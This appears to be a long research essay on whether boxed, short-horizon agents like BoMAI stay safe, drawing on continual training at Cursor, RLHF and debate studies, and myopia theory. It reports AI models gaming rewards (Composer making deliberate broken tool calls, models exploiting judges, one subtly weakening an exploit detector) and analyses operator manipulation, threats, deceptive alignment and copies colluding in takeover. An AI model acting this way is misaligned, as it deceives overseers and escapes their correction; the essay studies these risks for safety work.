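Continual training on real use breaks the boundary most thoroughly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, this way. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the small units of text a model processes) from users' interactions with the current version and turns their responses into rewards. It then updates the model, runs a set of tests and releases the new version if performance hasn't dropped significantly. The cycle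 takes about five hours.

Composer's training fails the timing condition by design, because the reward depends on how a person reacts after seeing Composer's work, and that reaction is an outside effect of the work. Most users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours or less often, which would leave more time for outside effects to influence the reward.

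Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to use a tool). Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the failure then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. BoMAI's rule for early departures avoids the same problem because an episode still counts if the operator cuts it short.

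The process also includes choosing between versions, which Cursor compared in A/B tests by giving different versions to different users. Jackson and colleagues report that edits were 2.28% more likely to persist in the codebase and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are sensible measures of quality, but whether an edit persists depends on what people do after the agent has finished, so a company that chooses versions this way favors effects beyond the episode. If each user also keeps the same version throughout a test, the comparison includes any effect that one conversation has on the next.

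The coding company Cognition describes a slower loop of the same kind. Its developers noticed that their agent lacked efficient tools for tracing definitions and references through code. They built the tools, added them to both the product and the training setup, and trained the agent again. Everything in Cognition's training runs comes from the production environment or from real users' feedback. What one version of the agent does in the world therefore helps determine how the next is trained, though this need not select for long-term influence over users.

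Continual training also removes the fixed limit that the length of a finished training run places on the incentivized episode. After six months of training, updates can have responded to consequences up to six months after an action, and after two years the maximum is two years. The episode may still last only an hour if each update responds only to the user's next message, but the length of training can't guarantee that.

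| System | Timing | Permanence | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoMAI in a working room | Holds | Holds if nobody alters the memory | Holds if owners don't choose versions by their outside effects |
| Chat reply scored at once | Holds | Holds if nobody regrades it | Fails if developers choose versions by users' later behavior |
| Day-long coding agent with internet access | Fails | Holds if the final score is fixed | Fails if developers choose versions by later results |
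| Composer under continual training | Fails | Failed for invalid tool calls until Cursor fixed the rule | Fails when A/B tests count later effects |

These conditions concern how an agent gets its reward. Many deployed models receive no reward during use, so they have no reward to interfere with. The risk then comes from goals they learned during training, which may or may not have met the conditions.

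### Would it be enough for the agent to believe in the box?

One commenter on the 2019 post asked whether the box has to work. BoMAI plans with its world-model, so perhaps designers could get some of the benefit by making it believe it can't influence the outside world.

When BoMAI chooses a single plan, believing that outside events cannot raise its current reward is enough to leave it no reason to cause any, even if there is a hole in the wall. The difficulty is ensuring that BoMAI keeps this belief as it learns. Elsewhere in the discussion, Cohen said that BoMAI lacks goals in the outside world "if and only if the box is secure". In the 2021 version, Cohen and colleagues describe BoMAI as eventually learning the true fact that outside intervention has no effect on its reward.

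Suppose BoMAI starts with a million times more weight on a world-model with a sealed room than on one with a leak, but the room does leak. The outside effects of its messages occasionally change its rewards by accident. If the leaky world-model gives each such change a probability of 50% and the sealed one gives it 1%, each change shifts the odds toward the leaky world-model by a factor of 50. After four changes the leaky world-model is ahead, because 50^4 is 6.25 million. BoMAI can go on believing indefinitely that the room is sealed only if the leak never affects anything it observes.

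Theorem 5 also doesn't apply if a leak could affect the current reward. The true world-model, μ, would have to include the leak, so μ would be non-benign. But the Space Requirements Assumption requires every accurate, non-benign world-model to use more space than μ, and μ can't use more space than itself. The assumption is then false, and a more severe penalty on memory can't make it true.

Designers could instead build in the belief so that no evidence could change it. Cohen described an early idea for doing this, in which BoMAI answers a question and the operator must then predict something about the outside world before leaving the room. People later score the prediction against what happened, and that score becomes BoMAI's reward. This would normally give BoMAI a reason to influence the outcome, but none of its world-models receives its answer as an input when predicting outside events,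 so BoMAI can't represent the possibility that its answer changes the result.

In this design, the belief replaces BoMAI's timing condition, because the reward arrives after outside effects have had time to occur. But all of BoMAI's world-models are wrong whenever its answer affects the outcome. The true world-model is then not among its hypotheses, which violates the Prior Support Assumption behind Theorems 1 to 4. Cohen didn't express much confidence in the idea, and recalled concluding while working on it that he needed a box anyway.

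A built-in false belief removes the agent's reason to seek outside effects, but it can also remove any reason to avoid them. For example, a coding agent that mistakes a company's live database for a disposable copy may delete it.

A trained model may not consistently believe that its actions have no outside effects. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano explains that training environments have to resemble a user's computer closely because the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one. When it recognizes a fake one, it tries tricks to get more reward, so it behaves differently in training than in production. This is one researcher's description rather than a controlled experiment, but it suggests that a model could learn that its actions have no outside effects in training and stop assuming so on a real computer.

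## What can a confined agent still do to the person judging it?

The sealed room stops BoMAI from earning reward through the outside world, but the person who types the reward is in the room with it. If BoMAI's text changes how the operator judges its work, the current episode's reward changes too, so BoMAI has an incentive to influence the operator. Its short horizon doesn't weaken this incentive, and Theorem 5 covers only incentives to affect the outside world. MONA, a training method with a one-step horizon, also doesn't remove the incentive to use tricks that raise reward within that step.

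The first draft of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* called the agent "benign". Wei Dai pointed out in the comments that there was no guarantee about what happens to the operator, and Cohen agreed. Dai suggested "unambitious" as a more accurate word, and Cohen put it in the title.

### Convincing answers and correct answers

Christiano objected that BoMAI gives answers that look good to a person but may not be good. Cohen and colleagues accept this. They write that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and that correctness raises its reward only as far as the operator can recognize it.

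Suppose the operator gives a reward of 1 for a proposal that convinces them and 0 otherwise. A correct but complicated proposal would convince them 80% of the time, and an elegant one with a hidden flaw 90% of the time. BoMAI would print the flawed proposal. If the operator studied the subject until the flawed proposal convinced them only 60% of the time, BoMAI would print the correct one.

In Dai's medical question, a truthful "yes" would send the operator out of the room, so BoMAI can lose reward by answering correctly. If it says "yes" at step 10 of a 100-step episode, it gets nothing for the last 90 steps. If it would otherwise have received 0.8 per step, it loses 72 units of reward, while a single answer can earn at most 1.

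A single reward for the whole episode would remove that drawback, but the operator would still have to score the diagnosis before a doctor could check it. The operator could only reward the answer for sounding plausible, so BoMAI would give whichever answer sounded better. Cohen conceded that BoMAI can't be given the task "respond with the true answer" when the question is hard.

Another commenter argued that a capable BoMAI would manipulate the operator whenever it expected less than the maximum reward, so it would never solve a problem harder than manipulating the operator. Cohen expected manipulation to be hard compared with other tasks, and suggested making it harder by having a second person watch the operator and set the episode's rewards to 0 at any sign of trouble. Dai was less hopeful, and put the chance that hypnosis or something like it would be BoMAI's best strategy above 90%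 if the episodes and answers were long enough. He also considered gentler methods, such as talking the operator into a worldview in which the AI deserves generous rewards.

The same commenter thought that an easily manipulated operator made a breakout less likely. An agent that can persuade the operator to give it full reward has no need to break out of the room, while a stubborn operator makes breaking out relatively more attractive. As Cohen replied, BoMAI has nothing to gain outside a sealed room, so this trade-off exists only if the room has a leak that BoMAI could use within the episode.

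### Do models trained on ratings learn to persuade?

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are expected to rate highly. A separate reward model usually predicts the ratings. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

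In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to win approval by defending wrong answers better, which is subtler than flattery. They used RLHF to train models on questions about long stories and on programming problems, then gave people a few minutes to check each output. The models became no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% for the stories and 18.3% for the programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, this side effect was much smaller.

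Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the story experiment. The code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model never saw the story. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only one experimental setting and didn't repeat the tests with people.

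In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say they left the story out of the reward model's input on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check long documents. This is a weak defense of the paper as evidence about ordinary RLHF, since a developer would normally try to give the model enough information to answer. But BoMAI's operator may well be in the same position as that reward model, judging a research proposal without the facts needed to evaluate it. Even then, the result is fragile, because when Fluri and colleagues removed the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling.

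Experiments with AI judges give clearer evidence. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker model. The rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The researchers could detect the fall only because they had an answer key, which they hid from the judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also reports that models trained with reinforcement learning easily exploit AI judges of mathematics.

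A model can mislead a judge without planning to. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) compared how often 14 AI judges rejected wrong answers with and without an explanation attached. An ordinary explanation lowered the rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points, and a deliberately persuasive one by 12.5. BoMAI could mislead its operator in the same way, by printing the explanation it predicts the operator will rate highest.

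Greater capability may make this worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes experiments by Khan and colleagues in which a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which lowered the judges' accuracy.

### What the operator carries out of the room

Cohen and colleagues consider deception a tolerable failure because it isn't dangerous. If a proposal turns out to be worthless, the operators lose some time but learn something, and can adjust the setup and try again.

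Dai thought the persuasion itself could do lasting harm. Suppose BoMAI earns full reward by giving answers that feel extraordinarily insightful. The operator may then want to share them with everyone. If the ideas are false and contagious enough, they could stop humanity from ever working out difficult moral and philosophical questions, even though BoMAI gains nothing from their spread.

Cohen replied that surprising things tend not to happen unless something optimizes for them. A superintelligence that tried to spread a ruinous idea would probably succeed, but one that optimizes only for a good score from a person in a closed room would have to do it by accident. BoMAI might make the operator devoted to it, but it has no incentive to give the operator the skills to take over the world. Cohen compared the danger to the worry that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. People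 were right to check, because the temperatures were unprecedented, but nobody had chosen those temperatures for their effect on the atmosphere.

This is a good reason to expect accidental catastrophes to be rare, but it doesn't apply to effects that come with a high reward. Cohen's case for BoMAI relies on such an effect, because a proposal that satisfies the operator is supposed to bring technological progress outside. Contagious ideas may also come with high rewards, since an idea that inspires an operator to give full marks is probably one they would enjoy telling their friends.

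The two also disagreed about trial and error. Cohen and colleagues suggest that after one proposal fails, a team of better-informed operators should ask for another. In the next episode, they would ask for the best argument that the new proposal will fail, and so on. Dai pointed out that BoMAI would also write this argument to convince the operators, so they would need another episode to attack it. If every claim has three objections and the operators follow them five levels deep, they need 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 episodes to examine one proposal.

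Cohen conceded that the search grows exponentially, but expected operators to get better at dismissing bad reasoning than at dismissing good reasoning. Correct reasoning would then become BoMAI's best way to convince them. Dai thought the episodes might instead expose one weakness in the operator after another.

Dai's more serious point was that repeated tinkering raises the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose that each time the designers block one form of manipulation, BoMAI finds another, and 1% of these forms are catastrophic. If the designers abandon the design after the first manipulation, they run a 1% risk. If they keep patching it through 50 manipulations, the risk is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Cohen disagreed because he thought manipulation aimed only at reward was very unlikely to be catastrophic. If the chance were one in a million per manipulation, 50 manipulations would carry a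 risk of about 0.005%.

Dai is right that the risk adds up, but nobody knows how fast. Patching may make it add up faster over time, because designers can block only the manipulation they notice. The manipulation that remains will tend to be persuasion that operators mistake for insight.

### Threats

BoMAI could also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. It would have no reason to call off the damage afterward, since it doesn't care what happens outside.

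Cohen and colleagues answer that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. The operator can therefore prevent BoMAI from carrying out the threat by not acting on anything it wrote in that episode. They add that a threat of existential catastrophe probably wouldn't be the most credible one BoMAI could make. If operators were known to respond to every threat with a reward of 0 and no further action, BoMAI would also learn that threats don't increase its reward.

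This works well against threats about the current episode, but the operator can't undo what people have already done with BoMAI's earlier work. Suppose a hospital is using a treatment that BoMAI proposed in episode 40. In episode 60, BoMAI could print that the treatment has a fatal flaw and offer to explain it in return for full reward. If the claim were true, doing nothing would leave the patients at risk. BoMAI wouldn't have planted a flaw in episode 40 to gain reward in episode 60, because it was then optimizing only for episode 40's reward. However, it might know of an accidental flaw, or falsely claim that one exists.

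### Two debaters in one room

Cohen and colleagues propose two variants of BoMAI meant to produce correct answers. One puts Irving, Christiano and Amodei's debate inside the room. The operator answers a yes-or-no question after hearing two agents, one rewarded for "yes" and the other for "no". If the door opens before the debate ends, both lose, so neither can win by recruiting help outside. The hope is that false arguments rarely survive an intelligent opponent trying to expose them. The opponent also does the searching that would otherwise take the operators hundreds of episodes.

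Dai noted that two such agents can't simply simulate each other, because each simulation would have to contain the other. Cohen's rough solution was for each agent to plan as if its opponent would always make the most inconvenient reply. None of the five theorems covers this arrangement.

Dai also described how a debater could avoid losing on the merits by claiming that its opponent is taking control of the judge's mind and telling the judge to stop reading the opponent's messages. Cohen suggested that the judge comply but then give the accuser only a 25% chance of winning. But a debater that really did try to control the judge would then still win 75% of the time after being caught. Cohen also suggested requiring the accuser to expose the manipulation in words while the judge keeps reading, which works only if manipulation is harder to carry out than to expose. Dai objected that people might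 have weaknesses that the wrong text could exploit as soon as they read it, much as an attacker can use a software bug to take over a computer. He couldn't find an argument against this in the debate paper, and Cohen had little to add.

Experiments with people modestly support debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser produced no improvement. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, where accuracy rose from 63.2% to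 70.1% after debate.

These gains are useful, but a judge who is right 57.6% of the time is not far above a coin flip. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of separate judges and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before their final verdict didn't help. If Cohen's team of operators goes into the room together, its members should probably vote before discussing the debate.

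Replacing the operator with an AI would make debate less dependable. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on code and logic puzzles. Debate helped in three pairs, and in those the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. A single critique gave most of the benefit.

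Human judges may also need to make a habit of relying on physical or concrete evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people tended to judge more accurately when they did, although the sample was small.

The debaters in these studies were not trained to win, whereas two BoMAIs would search for whatever text wins. The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closer to that case, because they trained a model to play both the solver and a critic who argues that the solution is wrong. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% rather than 72.6%. But in early runs with no word limit, the critic won almost every time because the judge favored its long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to exploitation of the judge unless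 designers restrict the players. That supports Dai's doubt, since adding an opponent didn't by itself make the judge hard to fool.

### Paying for better forecasts

The other variant rewards BoMAI for improving the operator's predictions, so the operator doesn't have to judge its text. At the end of the episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters a credence c, the probability they assign to the event. People later record whether the event happened. BoMAI tries to maximize the expected value of a score that is log c if the event happens and log(1 − c) if it doesn't. Cohen and colleagues call a text "enlightening" if it helps people predict better.

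Suppose the operator would have given an event a credence of 0.6, and BoMAI's text raises this to 0.9. If the event happens, the score improves from ln 0.6 = −0.51 to ln 0.9 = −0.11, a gain of about 0.41. If it doesn't happen, the score falls from −0.92 to −2.30. The last column of the table shows the average score that BoMAI expects if it thinks the event is 90% likely:

| Operator's credence | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score at 90% |
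|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.55 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.33 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −4.61 | −0.47 |

If BoMAI's credence in a claim is 0.9, it does best by bringing the operator's credence to 0.9 too. Persuading the operator to hold a credence of 0.99 would lower BoMAI's expected score. An ordinary reward for convincing the operator has no such penalty for exaggeration.

As in Cohen's early forecasting idea, BoMAI doesn't treat the event's outcome as something its text can change, so it has no reason to make the event come true. The room is still necessary because without it, BoMAI could gain by replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

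Cohen saw that an agent like this might find shortcuts. With a crude scoring rule, it could score well by telling the operator to answer "no" to every question about whether a drug will work, because most don't. The logarithmic score doesn't entirely prevent this. If 5% of the drugs work and the operator starts by giving each a probability of 0.5, advice to say 0.05 every time improves the average score from −0.69 to −0.20, about 70% of the possible gain, without any information about particular drugs. If the operator already knew the 5% figure, BoMAI could improve the score only by providing such information.

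The agent might also ignore the question. If asked how to cure cancer, it could reply that the operator has larger gaps in their knowledge of economics, and teach them that instead. Cohen's remedy was to choose events related to the question. BoMAI must also not control the choice, or it could steer the operator toward an almost certain event and get a nearly perfect score.

The score depends only on the operator's forecast, so a false explanation that leads the operator to say 0.9 scores as well as a true one. Drawing the event at random after BoMAI finishes writing makes false explanations less attractive, because the text has to help the operator forecast many possible events. Dai's worry about contagious ideas still applies, since the operator leaves believing whatever produced the best forecasts. But an idea that made people worse at predicting those events would now lower BoMAI's score.

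## Does training on short episodes produce an agent that cares only about the episode?

BoMAI cares only about the current episode because its code adds up only that episode's rewards. A neural network's aims are instead a by-product of training, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, in whatever direction earns more reward. Even if a developer ends every episode after an hour, the resulting model may still care about what happens after that hour.

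### One step, one episode or three hours

The coding agent described earlier works for a day and gets a reward every minute, so at 23:00 it has 60 rewards left before its episode ends at midnight. If its horizon is one step, it cares only about the reward for its next action. If its horizon is one episode, it cares about all 60. If its horizon is three hours, it also cares about the first 120 rewards of the next day's episode, so it might neglect tonight's work to make tomorrow's easier. Even a short horizon can therefore cross the episode boundary if it is measured in calendar time, which would undermine BoMAI's safety argument. Such a horizon can also extend to other copies of the model. If 10,000 copies are running at once, one of them could care about the next ten minutes in all 10,000 conversations.

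A trained model could also care about a period shorter than its episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes "return-on-the-action seekers", which optimize for a single action instead of the whole episode. They would usually behave like models that pursue the episode's reward, so they would be just as useful, but they might be less likely to try to take over.

Any of these horizons can describe either how developers train a model or how the model reasons. Training is myopic if its updates respond only to rewards within a short period, and reasoning is myopic if the model chooses actions only for their effects within such a period. The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* is about myopic reasoning, and warns that myopic training might produce it but doesn't guarantee it. It also says that nobody has a precise definition of myopic reasoning, and uses a simple example to show why.

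### Would a myopic agent press the button?

The example is an environment with a single button. Pressing it gives the agent +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. The agent's reward in each episode therefore depends on its own choice and on the choice its predecessor made in the episode before:

| | Predecessor pressed | Predecessor refrained |
|---|---|---|
| Agent presses | −9 | +1 |
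| Agent refrains | −10 | 0 |

Pressing earns 1 more in either column, so an agent that cares only about the current episode should press. An agent that counts later rewards should refrain, because pressing every time brings −9 per episode after the first, while never pressing brings 0. A model that deceives during training likewise gives up something now to gain more later, so designers who want to rule out deception want an agent that reliably presses, even though it ends up with less reward.

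However, an agent that wants only the current episode's reward may still refrain, as a long-term planner would. It knows that its predecessor reasoned in the same way about the same choice, so it may treat its own decision as evidence of what its predecessor did. This reasoning is called superrationality. If the agent thinks its predecessor made the same choice with probability c, it expects a reward of 1 − 10c from pressing and −10(1 − c) from refraining, so refraining looks better whenever c is above 0.55.

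Uncertainty about the time can have the same effect. Suppose that pressing takes 10 units of reward from every agent after step 1,000 instead. An agent that knows it is at step 5 will press. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past step 1,000 will refrain, because it expects to lose more than 1 unit itself. Similarly, a model that can't tell whether training is over might behave deceptively in case it can already benefit from deception.

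In another variant, one button ends the environment and gives the current agent +1, while a second button gives it −1 and its predecessor +10. An agent with a short horizon should press the first button. But it might suspect that its predecessor is only imagining it while deciding whether to create it, and press the second button to improve its chances of being created. Decision theorists call this kind of problem a counterfactual mugging.

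A short horizon also doesn't determine what the agent wants within an episode. An agent could care only about the present episode and want, in every episode, not to press the button. Some myopic goal fits any sequence of actions, so we can't conclude that an agent is safe just because it is myopic. *Open Problems with Myopia* says this problem is unlikely to matter in practice, because a goal such as "do well in training" seems more complicated than most goals that developers train for.

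The essay proposes a "dumb decision theory" as a remedy. An agent that followed it would always defect against its own copies, break any deal with its past or future selves, never doubt where or when it is, and refuse counterfactual muggings. It would also never turn itself into another kind of agent, or build one. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, meets most of these conditions but fails the last, because an agent that follows it can gain by rewriting itself to accept such deals.

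The essay suggests that planning with only the most probable world-model, as BoMAI does, might avoid some of these problems. But a commenter pointed out that if such an agent thinks it is probably in a simulation, it will plan as though it certainly were.

Another attempt at a definition is LCDT, a modified causal decision theory. An LCDT agent plans as though its choice had no effect on the decisions of any other agent, including its future self. On a causal influence diagram, this means deleting every arrow from its decision to another agent's decision. The agent has no reason to deceive its developers, because it assumes they will do the same thing whatever it outputs. But LCDT doesn't limit how far ahead an agent plans. An LCDT agent with a long horizon could still build a machine to collect reward for decades, as long as it didn't classify the machine as an agent.

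LCDT also relies on a false belief, so it has the same weakness as an agent built to believe its box is perfect. The agent sees no harm in an action that happens to manipulate people, and no value in advice that helps only by changing what someone decides. Nobody knows how to make a neural network follow LCDT, or how to mark which parts of its world-model are agents.

### What short episodes leave open

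Developers usually treat a natural unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation, as an episode and give a reward at the end of it. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* calls this the intuitive episode. It may differ from the incentivized episode, the period over which training actually puts pressure on the model. For example, language models learn by predicting one token at a time, but their training also rewards computation that helps with later tokens. Treating each token as an episode would wrongly suggest that training never pushes the model to prepare for later tokens.

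Even when developers have correctly identified the incentivized episode, the model may care about a longer period. Suppose they reward a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. It might learn to want coins within those ten minutes or to want coins forever. If both aims produce the same behavior for ten minutes, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't directly favor either. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so can't have selected anyone for effects a trillion years away, yet some people care about such effects.

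*Non-myopia stories* lists six ways in which a model trained on single episodes could acquire longer aims. Its running example is an AI that gets a reward each night for the stamps it collected that day. Training may favor simple goals, and "collect as many stamps as possible" is simpler than "collect as many stamps as possible by 11:59 p.m. today" because it has no deadline. A model could also acquire longer aims through imitation. A language model asked how a particular executive would run a company may simulate that person, including their plans for the next decade.

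The reward may also depend on a forecast. Suppose a programmer scores each new feature an AI writes by estimating how many users it will attract. The AI can score well by forecasting user growth itself and choosing the feature it expects to attract the most users. Every reward arrives within the episode, yet training has taught the AI to plan for effects months away. MONA uses such forecasts deliberately.

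Trade could lead a model to act on long-term considerations even if it cares only about the short term. Somebody might give the stamp collector stamps today in return for a payment tomorrow, and it would have to make sure the payment arrives. Or it might reason superrationally that if it helps tomorrow's collector, yesterday's collector probably helped it. Ordinary training should discourage superrational trades because they reduce current reward, but it won't do so after training has stopped or when a trade happens to raise current reward.

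The fifth route is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to protect an aim its developers would remove. Suppose training rewards an AI for collecting stamps of any color, but the AI cares only about blue ones and collects 30 a day when it could collect 50 stamps in all. If it cares only about today, it will keep collecting blue stamps, and training will keep correcting it. If it cared about blue stamps forever, it might collect all 50 to avoid being corrected, then pursue blue stamps after training. In that case, lengthening its horizon would raise its reward from 30 to 50. Training could also raise the reward to 50 by fixing the goal, so this route matters only if lengthening the horizon is the easier change for training to make.

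The sixth route is an outer loop of selection, which repeatedly compares whole models and keeps the more successful ones. One commenter thought simplicity was the most likely route, followed by outer loops and forecasts in the reward, with trade last. The essay's author called this order reasonable. Outer loops have the most direct experimental evidence.

### Selection across episodes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning algorithms designed to be myopic stay that way. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did one step earlier:

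| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step but reduces the reward at the next step by 1, so an agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. The agent's policy is one adjustable number that sets its probability of defecting. The learning algorithm gives no weight to later rewards, so a myopic learner should settle on defection, and the agents trained this way almost always did.

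Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for tuning learning algorithms. Many agents learn in parallel, each with its own copy of the game. After a fixed number of steps, the method replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of agents from the top 20% and randomly varies their settings, such as the learning rate. Each agent's score is its reward on the last step before the comparison. A habitual cooperator scores about 0 and a habitual defector about −0.5, so population-based training copies the cooperators even though each agent's own learning algorithm still pushes it to defect. Agents often learned to cooperate when populations were large, and more frequent comparisons also made cooperation more common.

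Agents sometimes cooperated even when the comparison came after every step, so a longer scoring period can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues also attribute the cooperation to correlation. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperation coincides with high reward without causing it at that step. To check this, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. The learner counted only immediate reward and chose a random action 10% of the time. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. An agent that mostly repeats its last action usually gets −0.5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates, so it can estimate that cooperation is at least as good as defection.

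The effect also appeared in a simulated news service, where recommendations change what users like and how often they return. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The outer loop favored recommenders whose users became easier to predict. Among recommenders with accuracy below 60%, population-based training didn't speed up these changes, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit this.

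Krueger and colleagues proposed a fix called context swapping, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step. An agent that cooperates then benefits whichever agent arrives next, so its own score doesn't improve relative to the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to near its usual low level, although cooperation still reached 20% in small populations with frequent comparisons. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

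These experiments show that setting an algorithm's horizon to one step doesn't guarantee one-step behavior. But they used tiny learners in environments built to reveal the effect, so they don't measure how often it occurs in language models. Later writers drew narrower conclusions about which methods are at risk. As Carlsmith understands it, ordinary policy-gradient methods, which strengthen actions according to the reward that follows them, learn to defect in such games. He also thinks outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than the training inside them.

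*Non-myopia stories* extends the point to engineers, who act as an outer loop when they try several training setups and keep the best. Picking one of 50 candidates provides little information, at most 5.6 bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two. But continual training repeats the choice. Cursor's five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 release decisions a year, and each could slightly favor effects that last beyond an episode.

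### A theory of which traits spread

Researchers have since begun to measure this kind of selection in language models. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average level to how strongly the trait correlates with success. In one experiment, the reward depended on an action's hidden quality. The trait had no effect on the reward, but the researchers varied how strongly it correlated with quality. The equation matched the trait's rise and fall very closely. A trait that no action displayed couldn't spread, however strongly it would have correlated with reward.

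Caring about later episodes could be a trait of this kind. Suppose half of a model's attempts come from reasoning that cares about later episodes and half from reasoning that doesn't, and each type grows in proportion to its average reward in each round of training. If both types average 0.80, the split stays even. If caring about later episodes lowers reward by 0.02 in every episode, the odds against it grow to about 13 to 1 after 100 rounds. If it lowers reward by 0.02 in only one episode out of 100, the odds after 100 rounds are just 1.03 to 1. Real training is messier, but short episodes select against longer-term aims only to the extent that those aims reduce reward.

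*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team verified it on several training pipelines and models.

An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward seeking more likely to emerge. There, sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking reasoning dominate even when it is very rare at the start. A plausible explanation is that reward seeking works in many environments. A model can try to work out what the grader will reward whether it is writing code, solving a puzzle or answering a customer.

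Training in varied environments is a reason to expect reward seeking, but it provides little evidence about whether a model will seek reward only in the current episode or for all its copies. Both kinds of model can seek reward in every environment. If the episodes never affect one another, both earn the same reward, so variety alone does not make training favor either.

### Reward for this episode or for every copy

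An on-episode reward seeker wants reward only for its current episode. A beyond-episode reward seeker also wants reward in other episodes, perhaps for every copy of the model with the same weights. Only the on-episode kind resembles BoMAI, and it is probably easier to control. It gains nothing from staying in use, so it has no reason to hide its misbehavior from a test just to reach deployment. A beyond-episode seeker does have a reason to hide it, and because its copies share a goal, they might cover for one another or cooperate in a takeover.

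Models may start out caring about more than the episode. Their training text usually refers to an AI by its model name, as if all its conversations belonged to one individual, and developers may then train it to have a consistent character. A model that begins to pursue reward after that might take "my reward" to mean the reward of every copy. One experiment offers a little evidence for this. Researchers asked a model trained to exploit its rewards to write instructions for a system that would detect such exploits, and it reasoned about how to weaken them subtly, although nobody would use the detector in that episode. But the researchers had built this model to misbehave, so it may not resemble one that picks up reward seeking in ordinary training.

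Training can correct an aim that extends beyond the episode when episodes interact. Suppose a model cheats on a task, and developers then reward it in a separate episode for honestly describing what it did. An on-episode seeker confesses and collects the reward. A beyond-episode seeker might deny cheating to keep the loophole open for other copies, and so lose reward in the current episode. Copies that share a codebase face a similar conflict if each is rewarded for its own part of the work, because helping another copy takes time away from that part. Trying to alter future training environments also wastes steps and risks a penalty.

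This pressure disappears when episodes are perfectly sealed off from each other. Caring about later episodes then never lowers an agent's reward, so training can leave that concern in place. The isolation that makes BoMAI's short horizon effective may therefore make it harder to train a short horizon into a network. Developers could let episodes interact during training and penalize models that sacrifice current reward for later episodes, but they would have to make sure that such sacrifices really lower the reward.

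A beyond-episode seeker under this pressure could also protect its goal. It would maximize the current reward during training, so that training had no reason to change it, and act on its broader aim later. Several considerations make this less likely than an actual change of aim:

- The two aims are similar, so a small change to the weights may be enough to turn one into the other. A model with a weak sense of self might need only a different idea of which rewards are its own.
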